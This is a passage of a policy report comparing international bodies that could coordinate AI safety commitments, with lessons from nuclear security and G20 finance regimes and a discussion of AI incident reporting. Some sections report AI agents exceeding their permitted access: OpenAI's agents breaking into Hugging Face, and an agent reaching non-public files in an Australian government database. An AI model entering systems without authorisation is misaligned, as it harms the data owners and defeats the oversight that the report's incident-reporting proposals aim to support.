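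The end of the summits can't explain all of this. Governments had already made many of the easier removals, and the remaining owners may want to keep their material or find it technically hard to remove. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine took up officials' time. Many of the people who compile the evidence also work for organisations that want governments to pay more attention to nuclear security. But Roth and Bunn, writing before the pandemic and the invasion, could already find no new international commitments or initiatives since the final summit, so losing the leaders' attention probably did contribute.

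Working-level officials also seem to have lost interest quickly. Less than two and a half years after the last summit, Holgate complained in an essay published with Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that these officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

### Russia and the countries that were not invited

Russia attended the early summits but declined to come to the last one. The other G8 countries had excluded it in 2014 after it seized Crimea, and it had stopped nearly all its nuclear security cooperation with the United States. Its absence mattered because it has the world's largest nuclear stockpiles. Holgate accuses Russia of trying to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

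The Global Initiative was the worst affected, because Russia and the United States led it together. Roth and Bunn had suggested giving it a larger role, since it was almost the only related area in which the two countries still cooperated. It suspended its work after they could no longer lead it jointly, and other countries have since set up a replacement. Putting the two main rivals in charge of a task gives it considerable authority at the start, but the work may stop whenever relations break down.

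The organisers never invited Iran. The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Security Summit Alone Won't Stop Nuclear Terrorism* (2016) pointed out that Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which regularly took part, do not. The guest list looked political to governments that were not invited.

The organisers argued that almost 200 leaders could hardly have negotiated anything specific, so they invited about fifty countries from different regions, with a range of nuclear programmes and political views. The results partly support this argument. Representatives of 125 countries at a 2013 IAEA conference produced a consensus declaration without specific commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*. The invitation-only summits produced hundreds of specific commitments.

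People involved disagree about how much the exclusions hurt the follow-up. Roth and Bunn think they made it difficult for the IAEA to pursue ideas from the summits. Holgate says the main arguments at the IAEA's ministerial meeting in December 2016 were between countries that had been most active at the summits. They disagreed about money, disarmament and whether to cover military material, and would have done so whoever had been invited. She was closely involved, but she also had a reason to defend the invitations. It seems likely that old disagreements caused most of the difficulty, and that the exclusions gave opponents a respectable reason to refuse.

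### The G20 and the rules for banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, G20 leaders gave the follow-up work to officials who already regulated banks. At their London summit in April 2009, they turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel hosts the FSB's small secretariat and provides most of the FSB's funding.

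The Financial Stability Board (FSB) cannot make binding rules. It relies on a process that starts with the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators that agrees how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Each country writes this standard into its own law, and the Committee then compares the national rules with the agreed text and publishes a grade. The FSB combines these findings with its own reviews and tells G20 leaders every year which reforms are late.

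The regulators have been willing to embarrass powerful members. In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade. Nobody could fine the EU for this, but investors and other regulators could read the reasons for the grade.

All the Committee's members put the 2010 core capital rules into force. The best-quality capital at large international banks rose from about 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13 per cent a decade later. Some of that increase would surely have happened anyway, because the financial crisis had frightened banks and their shareholders.

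The last part of the package has gone less well. Regulators agreed it in December 2017 and later set January 2023 as the starting date. American regulators published a proposal that year but did not adopt it after banks campaigned hard against it. Britain then postponed most of its own rules until January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. A monitoring body can report that a large member is late, but other countries may respond by waiting as well.

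Even full adoption does not show that the rules will work in a crisis. The reforms required the largest banks to have plans for an orderly failure. When Credit Suisse got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it instead of using the plan. The FSB later concluded that they could have used the plan, but regulators evidently preferred not to test it at such short notice.

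Most countries are not members of the FSB. Since 2011 it has invited about 70 more jurisdictions into six regional groups, where they can comment on its work but have no seat on its decision-making body. This arrangement has caused less resentment than the guest list for the nuclear security summits, perhaps because a small country without a global bank has little to implement.

### The G20 and corporate tax

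In 2013 the G20 asked the OECD to help stop multinational companies from moving their profits, on paper, to places with low taxes. Leaders endorsed a 15-point plan at their St Petersburg summit that September. The OECD estimated that the practice cost governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year, or 4 to 10 per cent of corporate tax revenue. Its staff had worked on tax treaties for decades. The eight G20 members outside the OECD took part in the project as equals. The OECD delivered the full package in October 2015.

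At that point most of the world's governments had played little part in writing the rules. The G20 and OECD opened the work to them in 2016 through the Inclusive Framework, a group that any country could join if it accepted the package. It started with 82 members, and by 2025 it had 147. Members pay an annual fee, which is lower for poorer countries, and let others review whether they meet four minimum standards:

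- removing tax regimes that unfairly attract foreign profits;
- preventing companies from abusing tax treaties;
- requiring large companies to report their profits and taxes country by country;
- settling disputes between tax authorities.

Governments have complied well for a voluntary arrangement. Reviewers examined more than 300 special tax regimes, and governments changed or abolished nearly all of those found harmful. More than 100 jurisdictions have laws on country-by-country reporting. Governments had a strong reason to cooperate because the standards helped them collect more tax.

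The next stage was harder. In October 2021, 136 of the Framework's 140 members agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on large multinationals and a new way of sharing taxing rights over the largest. Dozens of countries have introduced the minimum tax, but the sharing of taxing rights needs a treaty, which has not come into force. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States, and a year later the Framework agreed to exempt American groups from the main parts of the minimum tax.

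African governments had meanwhile taken their objections to the UN, arguing that countries that joined the Framework late were mostly limited to carrying out rules that richer countries had written, and that formal equality did not help a tax ministry with too few specialists to follow the negotiations. In November 2023 a General Assembly committee voted 125 to 48, with 9 abstentions, to start work on a UN tax convention. Most OECD members voted against, warning that a convention would duplicate existing work. The talks have continued since the United States walked out in February 2025, and negotiators are due to submit a text in the second half of 2027.

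The OECD side has a fair point that a second set of tax rules could make disputes harder to settle. But the vote shows that countries left out of writing the rules may still be dissatisfied when invited to join later, even if nearly all of them do. Including them from the start would have slowed the OECD down, but its members might still have preferred that to negotiating twice.

### Comparing the conditions

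| Condition | Nuclear security | Bank reforms | Corporate tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body with staff | IAEA and INTERPOL; the Contact Group had a rotating chair | FSB and Basel Committee | OECD |
| A reporting duty | Voluntary reports to the summits; none required on the action plans | Regular reports to the G20 and published grades | Peer reviews of four standards |
| Money | National budgets and donors; IAEA spending fell after 2016 | Bank for International Settlements and national regulators | OECD budget and members' fees |
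| Continued attention from leaders | Every two years until 2016 | Every year at the G20 | Every year at the G20 |
| Inclusion of those left out | They could join the Contact Group and some pledges | Regional groups, without a seat on the FSB | Membership from 2016, after the first rules |
| Result | Many one-off removals; weak follow-up of the plans | Core rules adopted; final rules late | Standards widely adopted; rival talks at the UN |

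The IAEA had a whole division for nuclear security and its work still declined, so staff alone were not enough. The clearest differences between the G20 projects and the nuclear plans are the duty to report and the yearly return to leaders. Both G20 projects had both features, so these three cases cannot show which mattered more. The G20 was also lucky to be working on subjects where countries benefit from each other's cooperation. A tax ministry gains revenue when other countries stop helping companies avoid tax, and a bank regulator has good reason to fear a badly run bank in a neighbouring country.

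The G20 also gave the work to the same kinds of officials who had prepared its commitments. Finance ministries and central banks sit in the FSB, and tax officials run the work at the OECD. The nuclear summits relied on leaders' personal envoys, but the follow-up fell largely to diplomats in Vienna who were still arguing over older issues. AI summits run the same risk if their follow-up falls to telecommunications ministries.

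The nuclear record suggests that a host such as Switzerland, besides naming a lead and setting a review date, could take the easy precaution of showing the draft to countries outside the summit before it is final. None of these steps would have prevented Russia's withdrawal, but they might have kept some of the 40 points in the IAEA plan from being forgotten.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

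Companies own the most capable AI models, which limits what any government can promise at a summit. Governments own or license nuclear material, so the president of a country with a research reactor could offer to give up its uranium and then order its removal. A minister at an AI summit can offer a law, a national testing institute or funding. Most of the countries present host no frontier developer and have nothing comparable to give up. Anyone who wants to model an AI agency on the IAEA faces the same difficulty.

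Nuclear material is also easier to account for than AI models. Producing it takes a large and expensive industry, inspectors can weigh it, and a country that has shipped out its last kilogram is unlikely to make more without a deliberate effort. An AI model is a set of files that people can copy within hours, so a pledge to delete a dangerous one would be hard to check. Another company might also train a similar model within months.

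The bank reforms are a better comparison, since private companies hold the risk there too. But banks already needed licences, and regulators could demand their accounts and send inspectors. Regulators also had a common measure, the ratio of capital to risky assets, even if they argued about how to calculate it. Governments promised at Seoul to work on thresholds for severe AI risk but have not agreed on any. Until more countries have AI regulators with access to the companies, an AI version of the Financial Stability Board would have little national supervision to compare.

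Governments' incentives also differ between tax and AI. Countries joined the tax project partly because each could expect to collect more money. A country that restrains its own AI developers may fear losing business or military advantage to one that doesn't, while the benefits of safety would be spread across the world. Banking has a milder version of this problem, yet a single delay by the United States was enough to make the United Kingdom wait too.

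Finally, an AI body may have less time than the G20's bodies had. Regulators took seven years to finish the bank rules after agreeing the first part, but banks still take deposits and make loans much as they did in 2010. If governments took seven years to agree a standard for testing AI models, the systems it was designed for would probably no longer be in use.

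## Choosing the bodies to coordinate AI safety commitments

Some AI safety work has to move much faster than the bank regulators did. A warning about a runaway system may be useless after a week, while a programme to train officials can reasonably take years. Governments tend to call both "coordination", but that word covers at least seven jobs, which makes it hard to choose a body.

| Job | What somebody has to do | What the job needs most |
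|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Read the research and tell governments what is known | Independence, and readers in every capital |
| Test models | Run comparable evaluations on the most capable models | Engineers, computing power and access to the models |
| Set standards | Agree common terms and methods | Experts from both the US and China |
| Notify incidents | Pass warnings from one government to others | Speed, and somebody on duty |
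| Track company promises | Compare what companies promised with what they did | Company records, and freedom to criticise |
| Verify limits | Check that nobody breaks an agreed limit | A legal right to inspect |
| Help poorer states | Train officials and pay for tools | Money, and staff in the countries concerned |

### The candidates

Access to companies here means a way to get information from AI developers that they haven't published.

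| Candidate | Legal mandate | US and China | Technical skill | Access to companies | Money | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODET, with the AI Panel and AI Dialogue | Assembly resolutions; the Panel and Dialogue cover civilian AI only | Both in the UN; the US opposed the Panel | 40 experts, few staff | No right to any | Six regular-budget posts in 2025, plus donors | About five months for a first report; longer for new posts |
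| ITU | Telecommunications | Both | Networks and standards | Companies join its standards work | Tight; AI relies partly on surpluses | One Council session a year |
| UNESCO | Education, science and culture | China; the US leaves on 31 December 2026 | Ethics, advice to governments | A few voluntary partners | Losing the American share | Two years for its AI recommendation |
| OECD | Broad economic aims | US only | Policy analysis and surveys | Voluntary reports | Core budget and grants | 15 months for the G7's reporting system |
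| Network of national AI institutes | None of its own | US only | Strongest of the eight | Some institutes test models before release | National budgets | Weeks, if members agree |
| Permanent secretariat for the AI summits | None yet | Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration | None yet | Companies attend the summits | A host or donors | Perhaps a year to set up |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Its own treaty | China only | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | First met in autumn 2026 |
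| New agency | Whatever its treaty provides | Depends on who ratifies | It would have to hire | Could become a legal duty | Members' dues | Several years |

WAICO began as a Chinese proposal. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa were among them. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* puts the number of founding members at 38 and reports that China was the first to ratify. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first meeting in Beijing. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement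 took effect on 26 November, but that may only be the date Russia's own acceptance took effect.

Interfax lists the organisation's main functions as making technical standards more consistent, helping AI systems work together and encouraging open-source development. A Kazakh government summary, published by Mail.ru before the signing, adds safe development and narrowing the technology gap, for civilian purposes only. Neither list includes testing frontier models or reporting incidents. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories. It warns against dismissing WAICO as theatre, since the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority. That seems right, because a ministry that gets its training and models through WAICO will probably adopt its standards too.

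The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and nobody has offered to pay for one. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a decent model. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty, its secretariat is based in the OECD's building in Paris, and both the United States and China are members. An AI version could keep the list of promises, ask each signatory for an update and prepare the next host. It would have no authority over anyone, but the United Arab Emirates would at least not have to start again when it hosts the summit in 2028.

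Governments could give a new agency every power they were willing to grant, but setting one up could take years. The IAEA started in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, even though both superpowers wanted it.

### Which body suits which job

The AI Panel is the natural choice to lead the scientific assessment because 117 governments voted for its members, but the International AI Safety Report has steadier staffing and funding. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), so the two teams could share literature searches without merging. Keeping both duplicates some effort, but governments would still have one assessment if the UK government stopped supporting the report or the UN could no longer fund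 the Panel.

The national institutes are by far the best candidates for testing. They employ people who can evaluate a frontier model, and several already have working relations with developers. A UN office would spend its first years trying to hire the same engineers at UN salaries. The network's weakness is that China and nearly all the countries without an institute are outside it. American and Chinese officials may still compare testing methods. Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

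ISO and the IEC should write the standards, with ITU handling those that concern networks, because American and Chinese experts already sit on their committees. They can't write a good standard for loss-of-control tests until somebody knows which tests work, so the institutes would have to supply the methods. If WAICO writes competing standards, companies may have to build two versions of the same product. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, has warned that fragmented standards endanger security, and it would help if China's partners in WAICO kept this in mind.

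The OECD is ahead of other bodies in tracking company promises because companies already report to it. It is less suited to judging those promises, since its members include the home governments of the largest developers, which may not let its staff publish a damning comparison. It would be better for the OECD to collect companies' answers and for outside groups such as METR to assess them. This arrangement would still miss Chinese companies and any American company that chooses to stop answering.

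Nobody can verify limits on AI development yet because governments have not agreed on any. Inspectors would need a right of entry to data centres, which only a national law or a treaty can give them. In the meantime, the institutes could work out what inspectors would measure, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. That work takes years and can begin without a mandate.

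Help for poorer countries suffers least from having several providers. A ministry can take UNESCO's questionnaire, ITU's training and a Chinese laboratory's free model in the same year, and may get better terms by letting them compete. The ministry does need one contact who knows what is on offer, and UNDP is a stronger candidate for that role than any body in the table because it has offices in most of the countries concerned.

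The remaining job is dealing with incidents, which has the least in place and where delay does the most harm. The sender of an urgent warning shouldn't have to choose among eight organisations. Governments faced the same problem after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and by September they had adopted a convention requiring a country to notify the states that its nuclear accident might affect, directly or through the IAEA. They did this in five months partly because the IAEA already existed and partly because radioactive fallout had just crossed their borders.

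### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets out the general argument, using the history of other international regimes. It identifies two main advantages of a central organisation: more political weight than many separate committees would have, and greater efficiency, since governments would pay for and attend one set of meetings. Efficiency matters a great deal to a foreign ministry with one AI official.

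Against this, they argued that a central body may be slow and brittle, and that it must choose between strict membership rules that keep countries out and rules everybody can accept, which tend to be weak. They were undecided about forum shopping, in which a government takes its proposal to whichever organisation is likely to approve it. A well-designed central body might stop this, but forum shopping also lets governments take a good idea elsewhere when one organisation blocks it. They concluded that locking in an inadequate institution could be worse than having many. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or left gaps.

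The Secretary-General's advisory body took a middle position. Its final report of September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations, as CNews recalled: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a capacity-building network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the others. The body did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, but thought governments might need one later if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

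Governments have since created the panel and the dialogue. ODET does part of what the advisory body wanted the AI office to do, so it partly serves as a centre, but it has few staff.

Much has changed since Cihon and his co-authors wrote. In the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), de Mooij describes AI governance as proceeding at three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where the other two might eventually meet. WAICO further complicates the case for a single body, because at least two bodies could now claim to be the centre, and the United States rejects one and has not joined the other.

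The test that Cihon and his co-authors proposed favours centralising some jobs but not others. The institutes have organised joint testing among themselves, and the OECD found a useful task that nobody else was doing. No comparable arrangement has developed for incidents. This is a reason to centralise the passing of warnings and leave most other work where it is.

### What governments told the Security Council

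France used its presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 to call a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The briefing was not binding, but it put the main positions on record.

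Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" and repeated President Trump's line that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as reported in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. But he left room for some cooperation, saying the Council and bodies like it "should focus on sharing best practices to build domestic capacity", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A network of national institutes and the OECD's questionnaire both fit that description.

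Fu Cong, by contrast, called for a consensus-based system of global governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency response, CNews reported. AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", he said, and "tech giants" should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". He also attacked attempts by "certain major Powers" to keep their lead through monopoly. Consensus would give every country, including China, a veto over whatever system emerged.

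According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that dialogue between them should be inclusive, based on consensus and held among governments. His position on national control was close to Kratsios's, but a dialogue among governments is hard to reconcile with the Swiss plan for a summit in which companies and civil society participate fully.

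Neither the EU nor the Group of 77 has a seat on the Council, though some of their members do. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to draw up rules together within the UN. Nine months earlier, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia, all EU members, had issued a joint statement recognising both AI's potential for peace and security and the risks of irresponsible use, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The EU as a bloc has backed the AI Panel's independence. The Group of 77's clearest statement is still Iraq's call in August 2025 for a real part in the process and help with AI capacity, and Fu's remark about rich countries was well suited to that audience.

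The people who briefed the Council agreed more about incidents than the governments did. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into in July, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, as dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* reported. Executives have an interest in rules that also bind their competitors, but reporting incidents would cause their own companies some embarrassment.

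### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the briefing, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and started a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing wrote "AI", and expected the next exchange "by" November where Beijing said "in".

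Neither announcement defines an incident or names the office that would answer the call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that makes its companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other online resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That focus would exclude an agent that quietly copied files, which Triolo's trigger would cover.

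Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these were or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the agreement holds, it covers an issue that the AI Panel and the AI Dialogue may not address. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month, so it is unclear whether the leaders' talks counted as that round.

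The channel shows that an agreement without an organisation can include the United States even while its government rejects global governance. The two countries that matter most can also make such an agreement quickly, because they do not have to accommodate anyone else's wording. However, a channel still needs someone to answer it. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and in 1987 they agreed that each would set up and staff its own centre for exchanging notices about missiles and other nuclear risks. The United States and China have had military phone lines for years, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take the Pentagon's call.

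The other 191 UN members get nothing from the arrangement. If an American AI agent entered both a Chinese system and a Vietnamese one, the United States would have promised to tell only China.

### When an AI agent entered an Australian government database

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on the day of the Security Council briefing. The Indian Express reported that one of OpenAI's agents had entered a government health statistics website in June and reached files, some of them not public. The public therefore learned of the breach 85 to 114 days after it happened, depending on the day in June, though the Australian government may have known much sooner.

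Several laws touch on a case like this, but none clearly obliged anybody to warn Canberra:

- Under the Californian law passed in 2025, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. The definition turns mostly on death or injury, or on a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The report goes to California.
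- The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which has no duty to pass them to Australia.
- Australian agencies must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal data is likely to cause serious harm. That duty falls on the victim, who first has to notice.
- The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, to which both Australia and the United States belong, lets one country send another information without being asked. It does not require it.

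There is also a UN directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, which the Office for Disarmament Affairs has run since 2024. Governments created it by consensus, and more than a hundred have named a diplomat or a technical expert to it. They may use it to ask about an incident or warn of one, but again they have no duty to do so.

Australia, as a close ally of the United States, would most likely hear such news in a phone call between their security agencies, which Zambia or Paraguay can't count on getting.

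| Arrangement | Who would have told Australia | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| ODET contact point, as in the hypothetical strong mandate | The US government, through ODET | The Assembly can only invite Washington to send a notice |
| ITU reporting format | A network operator that recognised the agent | The agent's traffic may look like anyone else's |
| UNESCO | Nobody | It has no system for urgent warnings |
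| OECD | Nobody in time; the company might describe the breach in a later report | Reporting is voluntary and slow |
| Network of AI institutes | The American institute, calling the Australian one | Members have no duty to call, and most countries are outside |
| Summit secretariat | Nobody until it next collected reports | Months could pass |
| WAICO | Nobody | Neither country was among the first signatories |
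| US–China channel | Nobody | Australia is not a party |
| New agency | The US government, under a treaty duty | Washington would have to ratify the treaty |

Under the deadlines in the hypothetical mandate, Australia would have been warned within four days of the American government finding out, if that government had cooperated. But the deadlines apply only once the government knows of the breach, so a company that kept quiet, or had not noticed what its agent was doing, could still have delayed the warning for months. Every arrangement in the table that relies on a government has this weakness, which is why Triolo put domestic reporting laws first.

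The network of institutes would, however, be better at helping Australia act on the warning. An engineer at the American institute could explain how the agent got in and what to search for in the logs, whereas ODET's four hypothetical staff could only forward the notice. A sensible design would therefore use a UN contact point to warn every country and the institutes to help those that need it.

The victim can also warn others. Once Canberra knew, it could have used the contact point, without American permission, to send a notice through the UN so that other health ministries could check their databases for the same agent.

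### One possible allocation

A drafter who accepts this comparison could divide the work as follows. Other divisions are defensible, particularly if the United States changes its policy or WAICO attracts a wider range of members.

| Job | Lead | Who else contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | AI Panel | The team behind the International AI Safety Report |
| Test models | Network of AI institutes | Chinese laboratories, through joint exercises if both sides agree |
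| Set standards | ISO and IEC | ITU for networks; the institutes for test methods |
| Notify incidents | ODET | The institutes for technical help; the US–China channel for military crises |
| Track company promises | OECD | METR and other outside groups, which judge the answers |
| Verify limits | Nobody until governments agree on limits | The institutes, to develop methods |
| Help poorer states | UNDP | UNESCO, ITU, WAICO and donors |

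Only the incident work needs a new General Assembly mandate with staff posts. The OECD's members would have to approve any harder questions for companies, and UNDP would need a donor. The Swiss could ask the summit in June 2027 to name these lead bodies in its text, after checking that each body is willing. They might also ask Britain to put the list before G20 leaders, since its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. That would give the lead bodies a reason to produce results.

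The AI Dialogue has no task of its own in the table. Governments would use it to hear from all seven leads once a year, which is a better use of two days than more prepared speeches.

The list is untidy, but a much more serious objection concerns the incident contact point. The American government has rejected anything resembling global control, and a UN office that received no notices from Washington would miss many of the incidents it was meant to report. Worse, the office would let other governments believe that incidents were being monitored. On this view, the drafter should leave out the UN, start with the US–China channel and the institutes' network, and let other countries join once the two main powers have made the system work.

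This may turn out to be right, but countries that are asked to wait have no assurance of ever being let in, and the nuclear security and tax cases suggest that they remember being made to wait. The American position is also less absolute than the speeches suggest. Two days after telling the Council that dialogue must not become governance, Washington agreed to notify its main rival. It might tolerate an office that forwards messages without judging anyone. A cautious sponsor could test this by asking governments to use the existing cyber directory for AI incidents for a year before requesting any new posts. If the United States sent nothing and victims did not use the directory either, the case for four more officials in ODET would be weak, and the sponsor would do better to try persuading the institutes to admit more members.
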